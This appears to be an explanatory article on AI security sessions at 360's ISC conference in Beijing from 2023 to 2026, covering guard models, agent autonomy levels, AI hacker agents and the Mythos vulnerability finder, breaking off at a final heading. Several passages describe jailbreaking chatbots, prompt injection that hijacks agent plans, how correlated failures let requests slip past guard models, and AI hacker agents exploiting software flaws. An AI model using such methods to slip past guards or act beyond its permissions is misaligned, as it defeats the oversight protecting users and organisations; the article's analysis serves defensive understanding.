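# AI safety sessions at 360's Internet Security Conference (ISC) in Beijing, 2023 to 2026

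## The conference, its host and the 2023 warnings about generative AI

The Internet Security Conference (ISC, 互联网安全大会) is a yearly cybersecurity meeting in Beijing hosted by 360, a Chinese company best known for its antivirus software and web browser. The conference has run since 2013 and took the name ISC.AI in 2024. Since 2023 its main speeches, especially those by 360's founder Zhou Hongyi (周鸿祎), have covered the risks of large models (the usual Chinese term for large AI systems such as the one behind ChatGPT) and the products 360 offers to counter them. In 2023 the speakers worried about chatbots that invent facts. By June 2026 they were discussing AI systems that attack computers on their own, and Zhou presented a Chinese counterpart to Mythos, a model that finds flaws in software, made by the American company Anthropic.

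### An industry forum and a product launch

The first conference ran from 23 to 25 September 2013. Qihoo 360's press release, *China Internet Security Conference to be held September 23-25 in Beijing* (2013), names the company as sponsor. The supervisors were the Internet Society of China and CNCERT, the national team that responds to network emergencies. The planned programme included keynotes, technical forums, contests in attack and defence, and "product and solution demonstrations".

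By 2019 more state bodies were involved. The ISC website for that year lists the China Cyber Security Association as co-sponsor and three bodies that gave "guidance": the industry ministry, the ministry of public security and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. The theme was cyber warfare. Speakers on the main stage included Whitfield Diffie, a Turing Award winner, the economist Thomas Sargent and the Israeli politician Avi Dichter. One talk was about selling governments zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers can use and that the software's maker does not yet know about. AI already had its own forum, one of about a dozen. Others covered 5G and digital forensics.

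The conference's main theme has followed the industry's concerns. In 2021 Zhou spoke about the theft, tampering and leaking of data, according to China Daily's *Data security key to big data-driven businesses* (2021). The date has been in late July or August in most recent years, but was 24 June in 2026.

Officials and academicians (members of the national academies of science and engineering) usually speak at the opening, but 360's own staff organise the conference. Huanqiu's *360发布ISC安全课、红客社区两大SaaS平台,打造数字时代人才方舟* (2023), on the launch of two 360 training platforms, one of which carries the ISC name, gives the head of ISC as Bu Sinan, a vice president of 360's security arm. Huanqiu (2022) reported that speakers launched a security platform for small and medium-sized firms at the 2022 conference, which had more than sixty specialist forums. The advance notice for 2026, Huanqiu's *ISC.AI 2026定档6月24日*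 (2026), combines a programme on AI security with early-bird tickets, a call for sponsors and the 360 products that visitors would see.

360's rival Qi-Anxin uses the same format for its Beijing Cyber Security Conference, whose co-sponsors in 2023 also included the Internet Society of China, along with the state-owned China Electronics Corporation. An official's appearance at ISC is therefore weak evidence that the government has examined, let alone approved, 360's claims about its products.

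Zhou founded 360 with Qi Xiangdong in 2005. Its security arm, 360 Digital Security Group, sells to "the state, government, military, enterprises", schools and banks, and counts 90% of China's ministries and 80% of the enterprises under central government among its partners. China Daily's *Zhou Hongyi* (2024) lists him as a member of the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the national political advisory body, and of the Central Committee of the Jiusan Society, one of the minor parties that China permits alongside the Communist Party. In March 2024 he used his advisory seat to propose security standards and evaluations for large models, according to 360's *《中国日报》等刊发全国政协委员周鸿祎两会采访*, a collection of press interviews. Page (2026), in *Sanctioned Chinese cyber giant claims AI can rival Anthropic's Mythos*, reports that 360 has been on the US Entity List,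 which restricts American exports to listed organisations, since 2020 over alleged links to China's military. In June 2026 the Pentagon described the company as part of China's defence industrial base, with ties to the intelligence services. 360 denies the allegations.

By the time ISC opened in August 2023, Zhou was warning about large models, but he also sold them and had earlier been enthusiastic about them. In a speech in May he predicted a new industrial revolution in which every Chinese city and government department would have its own model (China Daily, *360 Security Group founder*, 2023). In June 360 released a new version of its own large model (Ma Si, *360 upped ante in AI large language model*, 2023). Later that month Zhou told another audience that public models were weak on data security and trustworthy content, and recommended specialised ones for governments and companies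 (China Daily, *Building secure, trusted AI*, 2023).

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (a system does no harm) and security (a system withstands attack). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that the word therefore blurs the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests in English with a much wider range of issues, from the cybersecurity of models to the control of politically sensitive content. A speaker at ISC who talks about AI *anquan* may mean keeping a chatbot from saying false or forbidden things, keeping hackers out of a network, or keeping an AI system within the rules and permissions people have set for it. Chinese writers call a failure of this last kind loss of control (失控).

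Outside observers disagree about how much weight each meaning carries. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese firms, including 360, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, took it as a sign that Chinese and Western developers agree on safeguards against catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects that the standards behind such language put politics first. The CAC's standards of March 2025 require developers to test a model with at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly, and to guard against 31 main risks, the first of which is violating "core socialist values".

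Some of Sheehan's evidence points the other way. A Communist Party decision of July 2024 called for a system to oversee AI safety. The call appeared in a passage on disasters, food and drug safety, and biosafety, while a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. By September 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks. Both uses of the word are therefore official, and readers can tell which one a speaker means only from the examples the speaker gives.

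### The opening day in 2023

The 11th conference opened on 9 August 2023 under the theme "security as a service". China's first rules for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code, took effect on 15 August (Gong, 2023, *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance*). The fullest account of the speeches is a Global Times report by Ma Jun (2023), *第十一届互联网安全大会开幕* ("The 11th Internet Security Conference opens").

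Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave the most technical diagnosis. Today's AI models are neural networks, programs that adjust a very large number of values until their outputs fit a set of examples. Wu named three problems that follow from this design.

- The network is a black box. Nobody can read an explanation of an answer out of the numbers.
- It depends heavily on its training examples, so nobody can determine in advance whether what it has learned is right.
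- Its calculation runs from input to output and cannot run backwards, so nobody can reason from a result to what produced it.

Wu calls these problems built-in (内生) because they come with the method, so a programmer can't repair them like a vulnerability in ordinary software. AI applications also contain ordinary vulnerabilities and backdoors (hidden entrances), and Wu argued that the combination makes them exceptionally hard to secure and maintain. He made the same argument at the next year's conference, according to Ma Jun's *全球蓝屏"事件发出预警,AI时代网络安全威胁有多大?* (2024).

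Luo Fengying, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, said generative AI had unsolved problems with accuracy, truthfulness and values, and that many experts saw datasets as the bottleneck. She said some foreign open-source data was of poor quality, some had "values problems" and some broke Chinese law, and that a model trained on unfit data would itself be faulty. Here *anquan* covers both factual error and political content, and the remedy for both is to choose the data. Shang Bing, who chaired the Internet Society of China, also warned of data leaks, false information and algorithmic discrimination.

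Other speakers used the word to mean cyber defence. Sui Jing, who headed the industry ministry's cybersecurity administration, asked for AI that helps to detect, block and trace attacks, according to China Daily (2023). Howie Xu of the American security company Palo Alto Networks said petty thieves and lone hackers had been replaced by organised crime and "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for skilled, often state-backed groups that break into a network and stay there unnoticed. Wu Hequan, the conference's honorary chairman, wanted companies to replace scattered security hardware with cloud services.

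Zhou's speech dealt with two weaknesses of chatbots. One was their tendency to make things up, which engineers call hallucination. A large model composes an answer by predicting which words are likely to come next, without checking them against the facts, so an invented answer reads as smoothly as a true one. Zhou said ChatGPT invents things "with a straight face" when it has no answer, and he regarded this habit as the feature that brings it closest to human intelligence. Hallucination does not matter in entertainment, and may even give a novelist ideas, but a model that wrongly detects cancer in a medical scan could cause a catastrophe. The computer scientist Zhang Bo told the 2024 conference that people ask these models for varied output and that errors are bound to come with the variety, which suggests the fault is permanent.

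The other weakness was that a user can talk a chatbot into providing things it would refuse to provide if asked directly. Zhou considered this an entirely new kind of security problem.

Neither of these involves AI escaping human control. The introduction to Ma Jun's report does warn that generative AI, once out of control, could bring devastating disaster to humanity, but that warning is the newspaper's own, and none of the speakers in the report says anything like it. Zhou came closest when he said that problems of "safe and controllable" AI (安全可控) would become more prominent, but his example was a person getting round a chatbot's restrictions, not a chatbot pursuing goals of its own.

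Zhou did take up the larger question three months later, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Liu and Li (2023), in *数据投喂泄露隐私,算法生成虚假信息,大模型时代怎么防范安全风险?*, report an interview in which he sorted AI risks by how soon they arrive. Near-term risks are technical attacks, such as poisoned training data, which he thought comparatively easy to deal with. Medium-term risks are harmful content and misuse, such as a mediocre hacker getting a model to write better attack code. For the long term, he asked whether models that surpass people would be content to remain their tools. He answered that technology will have to solve the problems it creates, and that nobody should stop developing it over problems that have not yet happened. His answer did not include a proposal for controlling such a model.

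### The guard model

Zhou did have a proposal for the medium-term problem, which he had already presented at ISC in August. He suggested placing a small AI model, a guard model, between the user and the large model, and invoked an old Chinese saying about turning a man's spear against his own shield. 360 later turned the idea into a slogan, "govern models with models" (以模治模).

The guard can check the user's request before it reaches the large model and decide whether it is an attempt to obtain something harmful. It can also classify the large model's answer and withhold it if it falls into a forbidden category. The guard can be small because it only classifies text. It needs enough language ability to recognise that a question is about explosives, but not the chemistry to answer it. Zhou stressed that the guard need not be very capable or have any criminal knowledge. Because of this design,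 someone who tricks the guard can get past it but cannot extract dangerous instructions from it.

Using a separate guard model also means that an attacker has to get past two models. Developers usually train restrictions into the large model itself, and Zhou said in Wuzhen that attackers can easily defeat these built-in guardrails through "injection", which means hiding instructions in the text that the model reads.

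The guard is still a model, so Wu's three problems apply to it as well. It learns from examples of bad requests and may fail to recognize a new kind of disguise. It can miss a harmful project that a user splits into several harmless-looking questions, unless it looks at the whole conversation. If its makers set it to be stricter, it will start to refuse toxicologists' legitimate questions as well as poisoners' questions. Its lack of knowledge makes it safe but also useless in Zhou's own medical example, because a guard that knows no radiology cannot tell a false diagnosis from a correct one. The idea is much better suited to stopping users from talking a chatbot into harmful answers than to catching answers the chatbot has invented. Zhou claimed only that it could solve the content problem "to a certain extent".

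### What 97% accuracy means

Zhou said that government offices and companies had bought plenty of security equipment but still could not detect many attacks by state-backed hacking groups. 360 was feeding its records of past attacks, which he put at hundreds of millions of items, into a specialised large model. In trials, the model took over the human task of judging whether alerts from security software were real attacks or false alarms. Zhou put its accuracy at more than 96 to 97%, and said that a person who got above 80% was doing well and that the model would go into service once it passed 99%.

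Accuracy here is the share of all alerts that the model judges correctly. How useful a given accuracy is depends on the proportion of alerts that are real attacks, which Zhou did not give. Suppose that a large organisation receives 1,000,000 alerts, that 0.1% of them (1,000) are real attacks, and that the model is equally accurate on real attacks and harmless events. If *p* is the share of real attacks among the alerts and *a* is the accuracy, the share of the model's alarms that are real is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)).

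| Accuracy | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 200 | 199,800 | 0.4% |
| 97% | 970 | 30 | 29,970 | 3.1% |
| 99% | 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 9.0% |

At 97% accuracy, about 31 of every 32 alarms are false. Even at 99%, Zhou's threshold for use, ten in eleven are false. There are 999,000 harmless events, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are real attacks to detect. For half of the alarms to be real, the model would have to correctly dismiss about 99.9% of harmless events. A program that dismissed every alert would miss every attack but still score 99.9% accuracy on the same data.

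The model is still useful. In the example, it reduces the alerts that people must examine from a million to about 31,000 while missing 30 attacks, and its 97% accuracy is far above the 80% that Zhou allowed a human analyst. Volumes of this order do occur. Liang Hao of the security company DBAPPSecurity told Liu and Li that defenders observed more than 26 million attacks during the 2023 Asian Games in Hangzhou. The result also depends heavily on the share of alerts that are real. If that share were 10%, 78% of the alarms would be real at the same accuracy. But on the less favourable numbers, the model only filters alerts and people still make the final decision, whereas Zhou was describing a system that would make that decision itself.

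A score of this kind also becomes outdated, because attackers change their methods while the training examples stay the same. *Robust AI for Security* (2023), Fudan University's announcement of a talk by Yizheng Chen of the University of Maryland, describes a program for spotting malicious Android apps that was trained on a year of data. Its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in about six months. The F1 score combines how many attacks a program catches with how many of its alarms are right, and 1 is perfect. Whatever 360's model scored in August 2023, the company would have had to test it again on new attacks before the following summer, when Zhou offered the finished security model free to buyers of 360's standard products (China Daily, 2024).

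## Security models and AI agents, 2024 and 2025

The 12th conference opened in Beijing on 31 July 2024, less than two weeks after a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. 360's annual report, *2024 年年度报告* (2025), puts the damage at nearly 8.5 million devices and more than $1 billion in direct losses. Zhou told the conference that the outage was an early warning of what an attack could do to a society that runs on software. The outage involved no attack, so it can equally serve as a warning about security companies. The fault lay in a protective product with deep access to customers' machines, which is the kind of product 360 sells.

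According to Ma Jun's account of the conference, Zhou's own examples were driverless cars and care robots obeying a hacker's orders. Instead of breaking into each car, a hacker can attack the carmaker's servers, which are an easier target because the network around them is so complex, and send orders to every car from there. Zhou was less worried about an attack that stopped a robot while it was washing someone's hair, which would do little harm, than about one that ordered it to press harder.

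### Two classes of risk

Ma Si (2024) reports in *360 Group invest in cybersecurity large models* that Zhou, in an interview on the opening day, divided the dangers into two kinds. The first is flaws in large models themselves. The second is criminals' use of AI to write attack software and build phishing sites, which imitate real websites to collect passwords.

The article's precedent for the second class is a fraud that Hong Kong police disclosed in February 2024. Criminals used deepfakes, AI-made imitations of a person's face and voice, to pose as a multinational's chief financial officer in a video conference. An employee transferred HK$200 million and discovered the fraud only after checking with headquarters. The case shows how lucrative such crime can be, but it is a poor argument for a security model. The criminals deceived a person instead of breaking into a network, so software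 that judges network alerts might not have detected the fraud. A rule that staff must call headquarters before any large transfer would probably have stopped it.

Zhou presented less evidence for the first class. He said that most of the visible problems still concerned content, and that others would follow that nobody could yet predict. Zhang Bo told the conference that engineers can usually control the errors of ordinary machines but not those of generative AI, and that a model often cannot detect its own mistakes.

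In an interview that November, *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路* (Ren and Yang, 2024), Zhou said that AI systems have vulnerabilities and malicious code like any other software, and that traditional security tools should deal with them. He recommended that developers "govern models with models" to address hallucination and fraud with cloned voices and faces.

### A model trained for defence

The security large model, whose trial accuracy Zhou had quoted in 2023, was 360's main answer to AI-assisted attackers. Zhou began his argument for it with a labour shortage, telling the 2024 conference that China lacked more than a million cybersecurity professionals and that the existing ones could not keep up with finding attacks, responding to them and tracing their origins.

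Zhou preferred a specialised model for its knowledge and lower cost. A general model is trained on public internet text, so it impresses at first but lacks knowledge of any particular organisation's business. Developers can take a general model with about ten billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a neural network), or even a few billion, and train it further on material from one field. He thought this approach suited Chinese companies, which face limits on chips and data, better than racing to build ever larger models.

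360 built its security model on Zhinao, its general model, according to Huanqiu's *报告:360安全大模型行业第一,稳站唯一AI实战应用企业*, an article about a 2023 industry study. 360 can draw on more than 3 exabytes (three billion gigabytes) of security data and more than 32 billion sample files for training, though its annual report lists these as company assets, not as a training set. The amount of data is also little evidence of its quality, since a model learns to tell attacks from harmless events only if the examples are labelled correctly.

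By July 2024 the product consisted of six sub-models, for detecting attacks, managing security operations, tracing, managing knowledge, protecting data, and analyzing code for vulnerabilities. 360 returned to vulnerability analysis in 2026 with Tulongfeng, its team of cooperating agents.

Evidence of use is limited. According to 360's annual report, the company completed "test application and delivery" with more than 50 large customers and more than 500 smaller firms in 2024, but that phrase covers both trials and finished installations. The report also lists many honours, including two top-ten places in ISC.AI's own 2024 rankings.

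### Free, but not on its own

Zhou presented 360's decision to charge nothing for its security model as a matter of principle. According to Sun (2024), in *Founder of 360 Group Advocates for Open Access to AI Models*, he told the conference that AI should not become a few companies' exclusive source of profit and that every enterprise should have access to professional models.

The offer to buyers of standard products also covered existing customers. However, 360 does not sell the model separately, and the model needs 360's software on each computer and its analysis platform, the "Security Brain", so a company that protects its computers with a competitor's software must first become a 360 customer. Zhou compared the offer to exchanging a steam engine for an electric motor at no extra cost. He also declared strong support for open source, but free use inside a 360 product is not open source,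 which would let outsiders inspect the model, change it and run it without 360.

Zhou did not apply the principle to general models. He said every answer uses computing power, so developers may reasonably charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. A security model also uses computing power for every alert, so someone other than the user has to pay for it. Zhou said that advertising subsidises 360's security business, and he thanked users for looking at the advertisements.

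The 2024 accounts fit this description. Internet advertising and services brought in 4.17 billion yuan, while security and other business brought in 1.29 billion, 27% less than the year before. The company as a whole lost 1.09 billion. A free model could help win back customers for the shrinking security business, much as free antivirus software once won 360 its audience.

The free offer could also hurt competitors that have no advertising income. In June 2024 an editorial in *2024 北京网络安全大会专刊* (2024), a magazine from 360's rival Qi-Anxin, predicted that giants would increasingly dominate the security industry because smaller firms lack the data, combat experience and computing power that AI requires. Zhou said 360 had invested nearly 30 billion yuan in security research over a decade, more than the next nine companies combined. His principle suits 360's interest as long as the "few companies"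 are the developers of general models, but the free offer is likely to reduce the number of companies in the security industry.

### Why a model without tools is a toy

The theme of the 13th conference, on 6 August 2025, was "All In Agent". An agent is an AI system that plans a task and carries it out with software tools. Zhou said companies had found that large models reasoned poorly and could not do any work themselves. Reasoning had improved markedly within a year, but without "hands and feet", he said, models risked remaining sophisticated toys. *AI roadmap key to staving off challenges* (Ma Si, 2025) also reports the speech.

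In June he had compared a large model to a quiz contestant who has an answer to everything but cannot solve a practical problem. His example, as Huanqiu reported it, was frying eggs. The cook must first crack and beat the eggs, chop the spring onions and heat the oil, and a model that cannot break the job into such steps will not get it done. An agent works in a loop in which the model chooses a step, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. The agent also needs a memory of the steps it has completed so that it does not repeat them.

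### The levels of agents

Zhou graded agents on a scale like the one used for self-driving cars. The headline of *360周鸿祎使用自动驾驶分级解析AI Agent的五个级别* (Gu Yu 古雨, 2025) refers to five levels, but the article describes four. The scale ranks agents by capability, and the risk at each level has to be worked out separately.

L1, which Zhou called toy-grade, is a chat assistant that gives advice or companionship. It can mislead its user, but nothing happens until the user acts on the answer.

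At L2, a person sets a sequence of steps and the AI carries them out. Its mistakes now lead directly to wrong actions, such as entering incorrect data in a customer database. But the possible actions are still fixed, and someone can review them before the system starts.

An L3 agent makes its own plan. Zhou compared it to an employee with one speciality, who works well alone but gets stuck on problems that cross several fields. Nobody sees the plan in advance, so a reviewer can only check each action as it happens or limit what the agent can access. Hidden instructions in a web page or an email are also more dangerous than at L2, because they can change the plan as well as the content of one step.

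L4 is a "swarm", a team of specialist agents that divide up a job and share a memory. 360 said its Nano AI platform had reached this level, and that it could turn one sentence into a ten-minute film in 20 minutes instead of two hours. Sharing a memory keeps the agents consistent, but if one agent stores a false fact or a planted instruction, the others may build on it. Finding the cause later then requires searching the whole team's records.

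Zhou said such a team could carry out 1,000 consecutive steps, using between 5 and 30 million tokens, with a success rate of 95.4%. If every step were equally reliable and a single mistake ruined the task, reaching that rate over 1,000 steps would require each step to succeed about 99.995% of the time, or one mistake in roughly 21,000 steps. With 99.9% reliability per step, only 37% of such tasks would succeed. Either 360's agents repair most of their own mistakes, or most of the tasks behind the figure were much shorter than 1,000 steps. Gu's article does not specify the tasks or who judged the results.

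The token count makes the work hard to supervise. Agents reread much of the same material at every step, but even if only 1% of the tokens were new, the low figure of 5 million would include about 50,000 new tokens. In English that is about 37,000 words, or two and a half hours of reading.

On the driving scale, a car at the level above L4 needs no human driver on any road. An equivalent agent would presumably handle tasks in any field without a person to assemble the team, so people would have one fewer chance to notice a bad plan.

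The levels don't measure the harm an agent can do, which depends on its permissions and on whether anyone can undo its actions. An L2 workflow that pays invoices can cause more damage than an L4 team that makes films. 360 warns in its annual report that an attack on an agent may set off a chain reaction, and even cause serious physical damage, because the agent is connected to an organisation's internal systems. Unlike these levels, the driving scale specifies who has to take over when the car cannot handle a situation.

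### Hacker agents and artificial experts

Zhou told the 2024 conference that human hackers fighting human defenders would give way to humans fighting machines, and finally to machines fighting machines. In 2025 he said one hacker could command more than a hundred "hacker agents" and launch automated attacks in bulk. Two weeks earlier he had spoken of dozens, according to *How AI and Big Data Are Redefining Global Cybersecurity*, a summary from the company's own technical channel, 360 Tech Engineering. Neither figure came with a documented case, and both are best read as forecasts.

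The reasoning behind them is still sound. The supply of skilled labour limits how many targets a criminal group can attack, and copies of an agent cost far less than trained people. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, said at a 360 product launch that AI deepens the imbalance between attackers and defenders (China Daily, 2025). Defenders can copy agents too, but mistakes hurt them more. An attacking agent that fails tries the next target, while a defending agent that wrongly shuts down a server causes the same disruption an attacker would.

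The forecast also went beyond the evidence from 2024. According to Cisco's *打造强大安全护盾* (2026), a guide to defence against AI-driven attacks, Microsoft had seen no especially novel attacks of this kind in early 2024. State-backed groups were using language models for research, translation and help with code. By 2026 Cisco had tested newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI and revised its assumptions about what attackers can do.

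360 responded by giving its security model the ability to act, too. Zhou said that L4 teams could reproduce the abilities of senior security experts, who are scarce and take years to train. At the launch, 360 claimed that its security agents found three times as many threats as manual systems, worked ten times as fast and were 20% more accurate, and that agents could handle 98% of alerts automatically. At that rate, an organisation with a million alerts would have 20,000 left for people to examine. The figure does not show how many of the 980,000 alerts handled automatically were real attacks. The same service still includes human experts on call around the clock.

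In its forecast *预测2024:人工智能与网络安全* (2024), the American research firm Gartner observed that attempts to fully automate complex security work had rarely succeeded, and advised buyers to invest first in AI that supports staff.

Luo Laijun, vice-chairman of the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, spoke at the same conference and called security the "nonnegotiable baseline" of AI development and innovation its driver. He asked private companies to help write international standards, which he compared to safety belts. Setting such a baseline requires someone to decide what an agent must never do, which can't be determined from a success rate of 95.4%.

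### From a guard model to "govern models with models"

By September 2025, 360 had developed its small guard model of 2023 into a product with four agents. Hu Zhenquan, president of 360 Digital Security Group, described them in a speech reported by Gu (2025) in *360胡振泉:共建跨境AI安全生态,联合云南电信筑牢数字丝路防线*. One checks content for false, sensitive or forbidden statements. Another watches other agents for hijacking and for actions beyond their permissions. The third scans AI software for vulnerabilities, and the fourth assesses risks in advance.

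The slogan also changed slightly. In 2024 Zhou used 以模制模, whose third character means "to restrain". When 360 published its *White Paper on Large Model Security* on 8 November 2025, Hu used 以模治模, which replaces that character with one meaning "to govern". He presented the paper at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, and *乌镇峰会|360胡振泉发布《大模型安全白皮书》,构筑全链路AI安全防护网* (Gu, 2025) summarises its argument.

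It starts from four "genetic defects" of AI: everything is programmable, everything can be imitated, everything can be generated, and everything can be dispatched, meaning that the AI can call on other systems. Zhou had explained the first a year earlier while discussing cars, when he said that vulnerabilities are everywhere if everything is programmable. The Hong Kong fraud is an example of the second and third, and a hijacked agent is an example of the fourth. People buy AI for these same abilities, so a developer can't remove them and still have a product. The diagnosis therefore leads to containment, which 360 sells.

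The white paper divides containment into two parts. "Add-on" security is a guard outside the model that inspects its inputs and outputs. A customer can install it quickly and update it as new attacks appear. "Platform-native" security is built into the software around the model: the company's knowledge base, the platform on which it builds and runs agents, and the program through which employees use them. Hu compared the first to a bodyguard and the second to built-in armour. The difference matters most for agents. A guard that checks only text may not flag a request for a salary file, while a knowledge base with access controls can block the request because the agent isn't allowed to open that file.

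A guard model can have the same weaknesses as the model it guards. If 5% of malicious requests get past the large model's own restrictions, and the guard also misses 5%, then 0.25% get past both when the failures are independent. But if 60% of the requests that get past the large model also get past the guard, 3% get through, twelve times as many, even though the guard still misses only 5% overall. Failures are more likely to coincide when both models come from the same base or were trained on similar examples.

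One of Zhou's own statements supports this objection. According to Sina, he said in October 2023 that specialised models "inherit" the security problems of the general models they are built on. Zhang's claim that errors are inherent in generative AI also supports it, though the claim applies less strictly to a guard that only sorts text into categories.

Neither Zhou nor Hu addresses the objection in the reports of these speeches. The platform-native half of the white paper comes closest to a reply, because an access rule in ordinary code does not share a language model's weaknesses. Zhou hinted at this in the October 2023 speech when he said that a framework for agents could both extend a large model and constrain it. A model can act only through the tools that the framework offers, so the framework can block an action. Such rules can stop an agent from exceeding its permissions, but they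 can't stop a hacker from tricking it into misusing the permissions it has.

Moving from a guard model to guard agents also weakens the best feature of the 2023 design, the guard's lack of dangerous knowledge. A security agent that reproduces a senior expert's skills has to understand attacks and have the authority to change settings or disconnect machines. Huanqiu's notice for the 2026 conference warned that an agent becomes a new entry point for permissions and data once a company connects it to business systems, a warning that also applies to 360's defensive agents.

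## The 2026 conference: AI attackers, uncontrolled agents and the call for a Chinese Mythos

The theme of the 14th conference, on 24 June 2026, was "agents overturn security", but Zhou spoke mainly about Mythos, an American model that Chinese companies could not use. Anthropic had previewed Mythos in April and said it had found "thousands" of major vulnerabilities in operating systems, web browsers and other software, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Zhou argued that China needed its own Mythos. Sina's *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026) contains the text of his speech.

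Anthropic had opened Mythos to Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to find and repair flaws in important software. The group has no Chinese members. By Zhou's count, it includes more than 40 technology and security companies, among them Microsoft, Google, Apple and Nvidia, and reaches over 200 organisations in 15 countries. Anthropic offered members up to $100 million worth of use.

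In June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for general use. Zhou said the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff, and that the company shut off both models because it could not tell users' nationalities apart. The government's stated concern was that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Zhou thought this problem was too common to explain such a drastic step, and said Washington wanted an "absolute monopoly" on a strategic capability. Lawfare reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that both models were back on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order. This happened after Zhou's speech and fits poorly with his explanation.

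### Thirty years of scarce vulnerabilities

Zhou began by distinguishing vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, which only make a program fail or a computer freeze. A vulnerability in Word, for example, can let a stranger take control of a computer when its user opens a document. Security specialists once relied on encryption and passwords, but an attacker with a usable vulnerability does not need the password. Governments therefore began to collect and buy vulnerabilities, and Zhou called the past thirty years of cybersecurity a "vulnerability contest".

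Attackers and defenders stayed roughly balanced because vulnerabilities were hard to find. Defenders' systems had many vulnerabilities, but attackers found few of them, and slowly. Skilled people had to study code for months with no guarantee of finding one, and Zhou said 360's staff compare the work to winning the lottery. A good zero-day could sell for millions of dollars on the black market.

According to Zhou, Anthropic upset this balance by accident. Human programmers leave four to six vulnerabilities in every thousand lines of code, and AI writes dozens of times as much code. Anthropic taught its model to look for flaws so that customers would trust AI-written programs, and the model also learned to write attack code. Zhou's examples were a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many apps use to handle video. Mythos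 found the OpenBSD flaw in less than a day.

The first of the four changes Zhou listed was speed, which he said had risen a hundredfold. A software patch also reveals where the flaw was, so an AI system could work out the flaw by noon from a patch published that morning, and attackers could be using it by evening. A customer who takes two weeks to install updates would be exposed for nearly all of that time. Wu Hequan similarly said that defenders who only respond to attacks as they occur will always be slightly too late against a swarm of attacking agents.

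The number of known vulnerabilities will also rise, because AI can search old code around the clock. The cost of finding a valuable flaw will fall to under $1,000 of computing, by the estimate Zhou cited. Finally, attackers will need less skill. Zhou said an AI hacker with 60 or 70% of an expert's ability is still dangerous, because its owner can copy it at will.

The direction of these changes is more certain than their size. Zhou said in the speech that costs had fallen a thousandfold, but in an interview at the conference he put the fall at two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold, according to TMTPost's *周鸿祎一小时密集输出* (2026). Comparing $1,000 of computing with a black-market price of $1 million would give the larger figure, but the seller's price also reflects scarcity, profit and the work of making an attack reliable. An average cost per flaw can also leave out searches that found nothing.

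Even so, cheaper discovery would move the bottleneck from finding flaws to fixing them. At $1,000 each, Glasswing's $100 million would pay to find 100,000 valuable flaws. People would then have to confirm each one, write a repair, make sure that it breaks nothing else and persuade customers to install it. A thousandfold drop in the cost of searching would not reduce the cost of these steps by as much.

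### The second "one-way transparency"

Zhou used the term "one-way transparency" for a conflict in which the attacker can see the defender's weaknesses but the defender cannot see the attacker. He said China first experienced this when foreign state-backed groups hid in its networks for years, a problem 360 had spent two decades solving. The second experience would come from speed and numbers, because the other side would have copies of an AI hacker at work while China still relied on a few human analysts. Zhou said in 360's press release for the opening day that Chinese systems would look like a sieve to such an attacker. American organisations could scan Chinese software with Mythos, while Chinese companies could not even look at the model.

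This argument is weaker for software that both countries use. If a Glasswing member finds a flaw in Windows or FFmpeg and the developers fix it, Chinese users can install the fix too, though they are at a disadvantage until they do. Software made and used mainly in China is more exposed, because Glasswing's members have little reason to fix it and a foreign intelligence service has good reason to study it. China has encouraged companies to replace foreign products with domestic ones for security, so its use of such software is growing.

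### Is Mythos a nuclear weapon?

Zhou called Mythos the "cyber nuclear weapon" of the AI age. The comparison fits how governments behave, since they treat the ability to find vulnerabilities as a strategic asset, restrict who may have it and worry about its spread. Zhou also thought it could deter an enemy as nuclear weapons do.

Unlike a warhead, however, a vulnerability can lose its value as a deterrent once a country reveals it to prove its strength, because the other side can then fix it. Zhou's partial answer was that the power lies more in being able to keep finding new flaws than in any single flaw. A government could advertise that ability without revealing what it has found.

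The comparison fails more seriously on defence. Owning warheads does not remove the enemy's, but a defender who finds a software flaw first can repair it so that no attacker can use it. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws, an attacker's AI finds 600 of them, and the defender's discoveries are independent of the attacker's. If the defender has no such tool and finds and repairs only 50, the attacker can still use 570. If the defender's AI also finds 600 and the defender repairs them all in time, the attacker is left with 240. That number falls further if both sides use similar models, because they will tend to find the same flaws. Similarity between models weakens a guard model, but here it would help the defender.

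The case for a Chinese Mythos therefore depends on the same feature that makes the nuclear comparison a poor one. The case is also limited because an attacker may need only one of the 240, and Zhou himself said nobody can find every vulnerability.

In the interview he offered a better comparison. Attackers and defenders used to fire missiles of similar cost at each other, but now attackers send drones worth a few thousand dollars, and defenders shoot them down with missiles worth a hundred thousand or a million. This captures the problem of cheap attacks in large numbers but understates the value of repair, because an interceptor destroys only one drone, while repairing a flaw stops every attack that depends on it.

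The nuclear image was also good advertising for Tulongfeng, 360's vulnerability finder, which Zhou launched together with Yitianzhen, an automated defence system. Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026), a note from a research firm that follows Chinese policy, treats the speech as a pitch for Tulongfeng.

### Who may use the Chinese tool

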